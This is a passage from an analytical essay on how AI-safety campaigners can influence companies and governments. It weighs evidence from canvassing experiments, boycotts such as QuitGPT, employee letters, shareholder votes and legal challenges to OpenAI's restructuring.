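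Campaigns can improve their results by first finding out who is open to persuasion. In one state, Working America ran an early experiment and then concentrated on the kinds of voters it had persuaded. According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. In their full paper, they warn that results like this could be flukes. The method also needs large surveys, which a volunteer group could hardly afford.

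### How a deep canvass goes

In ordinary canvassing the volunteer makes a case, but in deep canvassing the voter does much of the talking. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in Miami, where canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes to try to reduce prejudice against transgender people.

The canvasser asked for a particular voter, explained that the voter might have to vote on whether to repeal a local law against discrimination, and asked for their view. The canvasser then showed a video with arguments on both sides and explained what "transgender" means. The canvasser asked about a time when the voter had been judged for being different, and encouraged them to compare that experience with what transgender people go through. Finally, the voter described whether and how the conversation had changed their mind.

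The researchers had recruited 1,825 people through a seemingly unrelated online survey. They randomly assigned half to this conversation and half to one about recycling, and 501 people in total came to the door. Later surveys found that those who had this conversation felt about ten points warmer towards transgender people, on a "feeling thermometer" scale, than those who talked about recycling. That difference was larger than the improvement in Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. It was still there after three months, and both first-time and experienced canvassers were effective.

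The conversation's effect on support for the anti-discrimination law, a closer parallel to AI policy, was less clear. The two groups supported the law equally in the first two surveys. Once the survey included a definition of "transgender", people who had the conversation were about a third of a point more supportive on a seven-point scale. The gap remained after people saw a hostile advertisement and was similar at three months.

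It is less clear why the method works. Dave Fleischer, who founded the team that developed it, told The Assembly that voters afterwards remembered only what they themselves had said and that the canvassers were nice. This fits the theory behind the Miami experiment, that people keep an opinion longer if they have had to think it through. But Broockman and Kalla tested the whole conversation at once, so they couldn't tell which part produced the effect.

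Their later work tested some parts of this approach separately. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) analysed conversations between 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters about immigrants and transgender people. Arguments alone had no effect on attitudes to immigrants. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, attitudes improved for at least four months. The improvement was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly four percentage points by the conversion the researchers use for elections. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) presents evidence for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

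AI safety groups would find this hard to copy. People who have lost work to AI can tell personal stories about it, but no one has experienced human extinction. A canvasser could ask voters about a time when a distant company made a decision that affected them and ignored their objections. That might bring out a real grievance, but it could lead voters to support consumer protection as easily as a treaty on superintelligence.

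Some evidence suggests that deep canvassing can change opinions about policy as well as about people. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), a field experiment, found ways of discussing racism that could build support for racial equity policies, but calls the method "not a panacea". In Trail, a small smelting town in British Columbia, the environmental group Neighbours United ran a deep canvass from 2020 to 2022. More than 40% of citizens became more supportive of renewable energy, according to Future of Good's *Deep canvassing*, and the council voted unanimously to move the town to green energy by 2050. The canvass can't be credited with the full 40%, since some people would have changed their minds anyway and others may have said what they thought the canvasser wanted to hear.

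Arguing with people who disagree can backfire. *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026) found that canvassers who argued against reforming campaign finance may have strengthened voters' support for reform. Voters also came to care more about the subject, and that effect lasted.

### Tests of messages about AI

Most experiments on AI risk messages show them to people on a screen. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. They were generally more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

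This supports PauseAI's advice to agree with people's worries and then add to them. A volunteer can bring up extinction with someone worried about schools without making that worry seem trivial. But people who become more worried don't necessarily join a group or support a treaty. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with climate change. Some short messages were persuasive, but they could increase Americans' support for action only to a limited extent.

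PauseAI's line about what experts say resembles consensus messaging, climate researchers' term for telling people how many scientists agree. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested this method in brief doorstep conversations with 158 Americans and found a change in beliefs. The experiment was small, and experts disagree much more about extinction from AI than about the causes of climate change. A passer-by who looks up PauseAI's claim will quickly find a well-known researcher who rejects it.

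Survey experiments also leave out much of what happens on a street. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, participants got briefing packets and answered questions about losing control of AI, the replacement of workers and safety testing. Hardly anyone outside a tube station will read a briefing packet. Suppose a message changes the minds of 5% of the people who read it in a survey. If 30 of every 100 passers-by take a flyer with the same message and 10 read it, volunteers will have to offer 200 flyers to change one mind. Researchers also usually ask for people's opinions straight after the message, before they have had time to forget it.

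Surveys are more useful for comparing two messages than for predicting how many people either one will persuade. Even the comparison can mislead, because participants can't easily walk away. Extinction might be the most persuasive subject among people who read to the end but the worst way to open a conversation, as PauseAI's volunteers suspect. Groups could test this by shuffling together two versions of a flyer with different QR codes. If 1% of people scanned one version and 2% scanned the other, a group would need to hand out about 5,000 flyers to detect the difference reliably, or 100 flyers at each of 50 sessions.

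The closest thing to a trial of an in-person talk is a book event at Harvard, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), where the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most, which is encouraging for street campaigners.

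However, an audience that starts at 50% is already far more worried than most people on the street. The survey compared the audience's answers before and after the event, but it had no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home, and it couldn't show whether the change lasted. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. The paper interprets this as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs, but they could equally have been swayed by a good speaker.

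### What volunteers get for their time

A rough calculation helps compare these methods. Suppose two volunteers run a stall for two hours and each spend another half hour setting up and packing away, for a total of five volunteer hours. Between them, they have 24 conversations on a busy day like the one in Brixton, or one every five minutes, and eight on a quiet day. Suppose also that one conversation in twelve leads to a sign-up, and that one in four people who sign up is still an active volunteer three months later.

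The low estimate for changes of mind is 0.58%, the average for personal contact near a general election, and the high estimate is 3.23%, the figure for ballot measures. A deep canvasser is assumed to spend four hours, including training and travel, on six full conversations, recruit at the same rate as the stall, and change 4% of people's minds.

| Method | Volunteer time per conversation | Hours per active recruit | Hours per lasting change of mind |
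|---|---|---|---|
| Stall on a busy day | 13 minutes | 10 | 6 to 36 |
| Stall on a quiet day | 38 minutes | 30 | 19 to 108 |
| Deep canvassing | 40 minutes | 32 | 17 |

The recruitment rates are guesses, which any local group could replace with its own figures after a few sessions. The last column is the least reliable. The effect of personal contact may be zero, and about half of the ballot-measure estimates come from letters rather than conversations. The deep canvassing figure comes from experiments on prejudice, and some of the effect may fade. *Deep canvassing using AI* had a language model talk to Americans about immigration, and only 30–40% of the initial change remained after five weeks.

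Recruiting volunteers seems a better reason to run a stall than changing minds. Someone who joins on a busy day and gives five hours a month, as Miller hopes volunteers will, makes up the ten hours within two months. Someone who only changes their mind may never tell a politician. It also makes sense to go out soon after alarming news, when the same five hours produce three times as many conversations.

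### Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote

Before Britain's 2024 election, Greenpeace set out to recruit a million people who would promise to vote with the climate in mind. Its volunteers borrowed the listening part of deep canvassing. According to Greenpeace UK's *How to recruit climate voters on the doorstep*, they asked people whether they ever thought about climate change and aimed to let them do 80% of the talking. They then explained the plan, asked for the pledge, offered a window poster and took contact details. Greenpeace called taking contact details "absolutely crucial", because otherwise it couldn't follow up with people or count them when it put pressure on MPs.

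Greenpeace UK's *Project Climate Vote* reports that volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors, made more than 14,000 phone calls and distributed over 63,000 posters. The campaign collected 223,737 pledges, less than a quarter of its target. Even if every door and call had produced a pledge, about 160,000 would have come from elsewhere, such as street canvassing and social media, so the total can't show how well door-knocking works.

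The 10,315 emails to candidates amounted to one for every 22 pledges. If both were spread evenly over the 650 constituencies, each constituency would have had about 344 pledges and 16 emails, with the emails divided among several candidates. A candidate could easily have missed that hundreds of local people had made the pledge. People gave up nothing by making it, and Greenpeace had no way to check whether anyone kept it.

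Greenpeace UK points out that the election brought three more Green MPs and that the climate sceptic Jacob Rees-Mogg lost his seat. This is weak evidence, because the Conservatives were losing seats nationwide for many reasons. Greenpeace also reports that politicians contacted it during the campaign to defend their climate records, which is more convincing. In October 2024, supporters took part in more than 50 local events meant to connect them with their new MPs.

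AI groups could avoid some of this loss by asking people to send the email before they leave the stall. If six of the 24 people who stopped on a busy day used PauseAI's email tool on their phones, they would send as many emails as about 130 Greenpeace pledges produced. Most would probably go to the same few MPs, because people at a local stall tend to live nearby. If they all had the same MP, four such days would send that MP about 24 emails, slightly more than the 22 calls per legislator that made a difference in Michigan.

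## Pressure through a company's employees, customers and shareholders

Activists press an AI company's employees, customers and shareholders as secondary targets, hoping that they will press the chief executive in turn. Unlike most people who take a flyer outside a tube station, these groups have some influence over the company. Employees can refuse to work, or damage the company's reputation by criticising it or resigning in public. Customers can stop buying from it, and shareholders can withhold their votes.

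OpenAI's staff showed how much leverage they had in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. But those employees had a job offer from Microsoft and wanted him back, whereas activists are asking staff to risk their careers to slow the company down.

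Google's employees changed the company's plans in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race wants each chief executive to promise a pause on frontier models, the most advanced ones, if every other major lab "credibly does the same", in the wording Financial Express quoted. Trazzi specified in his invitation to the July march in San Francisco that the condition includes China.

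The demand for a conditional promise answers the companies' usual objection. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers had come to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could realistically slow down alone. A conditional promise doesn't require a company to slow down until its rivals do too. An executive who refuses to make it has to explain why the company would keep going even if everyone else stopped.

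However, a promise to pause if the other companies do "the same" is ambiguous. If "the same" means pausing, every company could make the promise and keep training while it waits for the others to stop. If it means making the promise, all of them would have to pause once the last one signed. The second version is much stronger, and the group could ask for it explicitly.

Trazzi complains that chief executives who say what they "expect" to do haven't committed to anything. This is a fair criticism of the Anthropic Institute's statement that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. The group has been vague too. SFist (2026) noted before the group's March protest that it hadn't explained what it wanted a pause to accomplish.

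The group marches between the offices of the companies, whose employees could act on its demand. An engineer who agrees with the demand can raise it with managers, refuse certain projects or resign. For the September march, Trazzi invited employees to join the protesters' appeal to San Francisco's city government. That gave staff a way to take part without confronting their employer, though they would still have had to leave work.

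Employees who want to slow development face the same problem as their companies, since a researcher who stops work alone may lose the job and delay very little. They could make a conditional pledge of their own, promising to stop work on making AI more capable only once enough employees at rival companies had promised too. A website could publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company or the people. Participants could take leave, or come to work and do only safety research. The organisers would have to check that the pledges came from real employees without revealing to managers who had signed.

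A general walkout puts less pressure on the companies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026, with Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control and National Nurses United among its partners. A nurse who takes part shows that she is worried about AI, but her absence doesn't delay a training run.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest collective action by AI company staff so far required much less of them. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter on 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance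 tools" needed to control the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jacob Coxon also signed, several weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. The letter had about ten times as many signatories as the employees' 2024 appeal for SB 1047.

Nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a launch-day copy of the list, with 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask calculated that evening that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. These percentages rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn, and Google's is the least reliable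 because it seems to divide signatories from the whole company by the staff of its AI division.

These percentages don't show how much labour the signatories could withhold. The list mixes senior researchers with recruiters and salespeople, and the letter didn't threaten a stoppage. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, so some employees evidently saw a risk in signing even a statement that their industry's leaders were signing.

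Anthropic endorsed the letter the same day. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace frontier model development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

Endorsing the letter required little, since it asked for action from Washington rather than from the companies. According to The Next Web, critics replied that the companies could simply stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but objected to its cautious wording, including its claim that society "may need" the option to buy time. The blogger thezvi defended this caution as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Some signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that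 deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 and its successor. Employees also circulated the letter among themselves, Bloomberg reporters Metz and Ghaffary wrote in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. It is unclear how staff and the nonprofits divided the work.

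There is no comparable evidence for the protest groups. Stop the AI Race had marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 17 days before the letter, so the timing is consistent with some influence. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack only the week before the letter, which gave employees a far more alarming reason to sign. Signatories such as Matthew Rahtz of Google and Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote publicly about the speed of progress and the pressure of competition.

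The letter's organisers also avoided the marchers' vocabulary by writing of "pacing" development rather than pausing it, which thezvi considered one of their best decisions. The marchers may have helped by making pacing sound moderate, a form of the radical flank effect, but nobody has tested this. Encode and Guidelight could help clarify the letter's origins by publishing the date of the first draft. If they started drafting before OpenAI disclosed the hack, the hack can't have been the original motive, though it may still explain why so many people signed.

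The companies' leaders soon went further than the letter. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. This endorsement was not a promise to pause. The letter may have made it easier by showing executives that rivals' senior scientists shared their concerns. But the endorsement also followed Coxon's resignation and weeks of bad news, so the letter can't fully explain it.

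### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app, began over politics. It spread through Reddit and Instagram in early February 2026, according to *QuitGPT is going viral* in Tom's Guide. One of its main complaints was that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew much larger at the end of the month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, whose terms Anthropic had refused.

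The organisers' count of participants rose from 700,000 to 1.2 million, then 2.5 million and eventually four million, but it didn't measure how many people had stopped using ChatGPT. The 2.5 million included anyone who had shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* explained that the four million combined signatures on the campaign's website with social media shares and app usage data. Someone who signed, posted about the boycott and deleted the app might therefore be counted three times.

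Independent estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower do show a reaction (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold. On 2 March, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

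The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but the total was still only 2% below its level on 23 February. Because 23 February was a Monday, when people probably use ChatGPT more for work, the boycott may not explain even that 2% drop. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the following Monday. Lee gives percentages for uninstalls rather than totals, so the number of uninstalls may have been small even after a fourfold increase.

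Lee links the changes to the Pentagon deal and doesn't mention QuitGPT. Many people who deleted the app may have read about the deal in the news and never heard of the campaign. QuitGPT includes usage data in its total, so it may be counting these people as participants.

Even if all four million had stopped using ChatGPT, the loss would have equaled about 0.3% of its 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. By then, ChatGPT had gained roughly 300 million weekly users since the boycott's peak. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to see in the total.

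OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within days to restrict domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked opportunistic. Employees, journalists and lawmakers had also criticised the deal, so it is hard to say how much the loss of customers contributed to the change.

A boycott of one company is poorly suited to slowing AI development as a whole. Many people who left ChatGPT went to Claude, so their subscriptions paid for another company's models. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI saves some computing costs when they leave, though it loses people it could show advertisements to. An AI safety group might do better to ask customers to favour whichever company first makes a binding conditional promise to pause. Companies with thousands of paid accounts would have more influence than individuals, and their staff and customers could press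 them to use it.

### When boycotts and protests hurt companies

Research on earlier campaigns suggests that a boycott can work without reducing sales much. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Most of the companies made no concessions, but they were more likely to do so when the boycott got a great deal of press coverage, and when their reputation or sales had been falling before it began. Press coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had already declined.

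King could only compare boycotts as they happened, so the coverage may not have caused the concessions. Journalists may write more about campaigns that look likely to win. He also left out boycotts that no major newspaper covered, which presumably failed more often.

QuitGPT fits the pattern fairly well. It received heavy media coverage, which may help explain why OpenAI changed the contract, but ChatGPT was still growing, so the company had little reason to concede anything more. OpenAI was probably more vulnerable in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack had damaged its reputation. A boycott started then to demand a specific safety measure would have had a better chance of success than one started in February.

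King and Sarah Soule's *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007) examined how investors reacted to protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. For the days around each protest, they compared the change in the company's share price with the change they estimated from the rest of the market. Share prices fell by roughly 0.4% to 1% more than expected.

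A 0.4% fall in the share price of a company worth $3 trillion would cut its market value by $12 billion, far more than any volunteer group could cost it in lost sales. But the loss may not last, and large technology companies' shares often move by 1% on an ordinary day, so an executive couldn't tell from the share price whether a march had affected it.

AI protests should also have less effect than the average protest in the study. King and Soule found smaller falls in share price for companies that had already been in the news a lot, as the big AI companies are nearly every day. The falls were larger when protests concerned workers or consumers and when they got more coverage, so a protest about layoffs or harm to users might worry investors more than one about extinction. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic remain private, they have no daily share price for a protest to lower.

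### Shareholder resolutions

A shareholder in a listed American company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Under the usual rules, the shareholder must have held $2,000 of shares for at least three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proposal can be up to 500 words long. Unless the company gets it excluded, it goes on the ballot, usually with the board's written reasons for opposing it. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they win a majority.

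An AI safety volunteer who bought $2,000 of Alphabet shares after the alarming news of September 2026 would have to wait until September 2029 to file a shareholder proposal. Groups can avoid the delay by finding a sympathetic investor who already qualifies. In November 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the process, gave companies more freedom to leave proposals off the ballot by announcing that it would stop ruling on most disputes over exclusion for the coming season.

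Shareholder proposals have almost no chance of passing at Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, or at Meta, because the founders can defeat them however everyone else votes. Both companies have a class of shares with ten votes each, which the founders mostly hold. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% at Meta.

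Shareholder votes can still show what investors other than the founders think. In 2024, Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI. The proposal won about 18% of the vote at Alphabet and 17% at Meta. If the founders voted against it, it won more than a third of the remaining votes at Alphabet and more than two fifths at Meta.

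Shareholder proposals on AI have won a larger share of the vote at companies without a controlling founder. A trade union's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won about 37% in early 2024. That December, about 36% of the votes at Microsoft supported a report on how the company obtained data to train AI. These were strong results for proposals that management opposed, but both asked only for a report, and investors who want to know more about a risk wouldn't necessarily vote to halt the company's most valuable project.

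Small investors can't file shareholder proposals at OpenAI or Anthropic until those companies' shares trade publicly. But they can file them at companies that own large stakes in the two, such as Microsoft (OpenAI) and Amazon (Anthropic), and could ask how those companies use their influence over safety decisions.

A stock market listing might not give activist shareholders much power either. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to choose most of the board. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. The companies adopted these arrangements to protect their missions from investors who care only about profit, but the arrangements would also protect management from investors who want a pause.

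### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025, PauseAI UK put pressure on Google DeepMind through politicians. More than 60 of them signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, which accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute hadn't been able to test the model before release. The commitments were voluntary, so the letter relied on embarrassment and on the possibility that the signatories would support binding rules.

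In November, Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, and this time it gave the institute early access. It also named several of the outside organisations that had tested the model. PauseAI had been asking for this since its mock trial in June. Because the change matches a specific earlier request, it is better evidence of influence than a general promise to be more careful would be.

But Google may well have done the same without the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let the institute test models before release, so early access was becoming normal for large developers. Journalists and AI policy researchers had been criticising the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro since the spring. Google had also released that model as an experiment at first, which may be why it skipped steps it would take for a bigger launch.

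Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro after the letter, but this is only weak evidence that the letter worked. Suppose there was a 70% chance that Google would give access without the letter and an 85% chance with it, which would be a large effect for a small volunteer group. Given that Google did provide access, there would still be only about an 18% chance that the letter made the difference. That chance would be much higher if Google had been determined to keep the institute out, but there is no sign that it was.

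The institute or Google could clear up much of the uncertainty about the letter's effect by disclosing when they began discussing access to Gemini 3 Pro. If those talks started before August, the letter is very unlikely to have prompted them. The letter is more likely to have had an effect in Parliament, where several of the MPs who signed it later spoke in the December debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK helped to organise.

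## Complaints to regulators, court briefs and appeals to attorneys general

PauseAI UK could only embarrass Google DeepMind, but activists can ask a regulator, a judge or a state attorney general to intervene when a company may have broken a law or a legal duty. The largest campaign of this kind opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. The campaign ended with written commitments from OpenAI, though officials had started looking into the plan before most campaigners wrote to them.

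### Who decides

Anyone can send a complaint to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. The agency can decline to investigate without explaining why. An amicus brief goes to a judge already hearing a dispute between other parties. Trial judges can refuse a brief, or accept it and then disregard it.

Activists usually can't bring a lawsuit themselves, because a plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing. The plaintiff must have suffered a real injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a court can remedy. Courts use this rule to reject "generalized grievances" that everyone shares, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous blog post. The threat of human extinction from AI is such a grievance, since it concerns everyone equally and the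 harm hasn't happened.

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue a charity's directors for misusing its assets, which private citizens can't do. A charity has no owners to bring such a suit, so the attorney general acts on behalf of the people the charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general had this power because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's had it because that office supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

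### OpenAI's plan and the two briefs

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science.

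Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, had already sued to stop the change. In late December 2024, Encode, the youth-led group behind California's AI safety bills, filed an amicus brief supporting him. Encode argued that OpenAI had made binding commitments to the public to develop AI safely, and that removing the nonprofit's control would undermine them. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton backed Encode's position.

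Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, along with one from Delaware's attorney general. In March 2025 she refused to block the restructuring but offered an early trial. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's emails with the other founders had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use his donations for a particular purpose. She wrote that if they had, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. Encode had also argued that an injunction would serve the public interest, but because of the dangers of advanced AI, so her reasoning shows little sign of the brief's influence.

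In *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the judge had gone out of her way to signal that the claim could succeed if somebody with clear standing brought it. The pseudonymous blogger, who isn't a lawyer, responded by citing a footnote in which the judge found Musk's standing sufficient for the time being. The judge doubted whether anyone had made him a binding promise. The footnote supports the blogger on standing, but Lovely was right that the attorneys general were in a stronger position, because their authority came from OpenAI's status as a charity and didn't depend on what its founders had told Musk.

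Twelve former OpenAI employees also tried to file a brief in April 2025. The judge turned it down because it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues", according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. Timing may explain why she treated Encode's brief differently. Encode filed when she was considering an injunction, which required her to weigh the public interest. By the time the employees filed, she was considering whether to dismiss Musk's claims. At that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they support a legal claim, so the employees' inside knowledge was of little use to her.

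### Not For Private Gain

The attorneys general, by contrast, could investigate the facts. Thirty-seven people and organisations, including ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and several law professors, wrote to them in April 2025 (Not for Private Gain, *An Open Letter*, 2025). The signatories argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and that building it was only one way to serve that purpose. They concluded that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

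The signatories asked the attorneys general to question OpenAI about its reasons, stop the restructuring and protect six safeguards. On 5 May, 18 days after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

In Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2025), a smaller group of signatories explained why this might not mean much. The directors of a public benefit corporation normally only have to balance its mission against profit. Only large shareholders can sue them for neglecting the mission, and no reported case showed any doing so in the more than ten years since Delaware created this type of company. The group now asked that the company's founding document put the mission above all other interests, and that either the nonprofit be able to fire the company's directors and executives or somebody else have the power to enforce the mission.

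OpenAI agreed to terms with both attorneys general in October. The table compares the original six safeguards with the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| What the letter asked to protect | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that attorneys general can enforce | The nonprofit's directors do, and they appoint and can remove the company's directors |
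| A cap on investors' profits | No cap |
| A majority of independent directors | Yes, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| The nonprofit owns artificial general intelligence | The nonprofit gets access to the company's technology |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to success | The company will publish the charter that contains this promise |

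The campaigners got one safeguard more or less in full and parts of three others. They did better on the narrower requests they made in May. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, a power that Not for Private Gain had described as undecided in the spring. The company's founding document also puts the mission first, but only on matters of safety and security.

The agreement's most relevant term for AI safety covers the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But the memorandum says the committee already had this power, so the agreement only protected it. The committee's independence is also limited. Its chair can't sit on the company's board, but only one other director of the nonprofit has to stay off that board, so the rest may be overseeing themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported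 that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

California's attorney general also gained some continuing oversight. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit approves a change to the company's mission or control, and senior staff must be available for quarterly meetings. Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so a campaigner who thinks the company has broken it must persuade the attorney general to act.

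### How much the campaign contributed

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before Encode's brief and six months before the open letter, so neither can have prompted it. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. Her office attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

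Others were pressing the same officials. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 that the conversion would "set a dangerous precedent", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him on 9 April 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI and had offered to buy the nonprofit's assets. In February, two months before the letter, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend him off, which would have been a form of nonprofit control.

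The campaign is more likely to have influenced the details. The limited duty to put the mission first and the power to remove directors resemble what the signatories requested in May, when OpenAI had committed to neither. But lawyers for the two attorneys general could have thought of both without help. If the attorneys general release their drafts, researchers could check whether those clauses appeared before or after the May letter.

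The petition did at least make OpenAI defend its plan in writing. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions". *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a critical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that OpenAI conceded that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors. This admission supports the argument that the oversight had some force.

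### The end of Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case reached trial in spring 2026. He wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring. After three weeks of evidence, the jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

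The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit, not the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal. After more than two years of litigation by the richest man in the world, no court had decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

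The attorneys general's agreement may also have reduced Musk's chances. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. Encode also took a risk by supporting Musk's request, because OpenAI dismissed the suit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Campaigners who wrote directly to the attorneys general didn't have to side with an OpenAI competitor.

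### Whether amicus briefs influence judges

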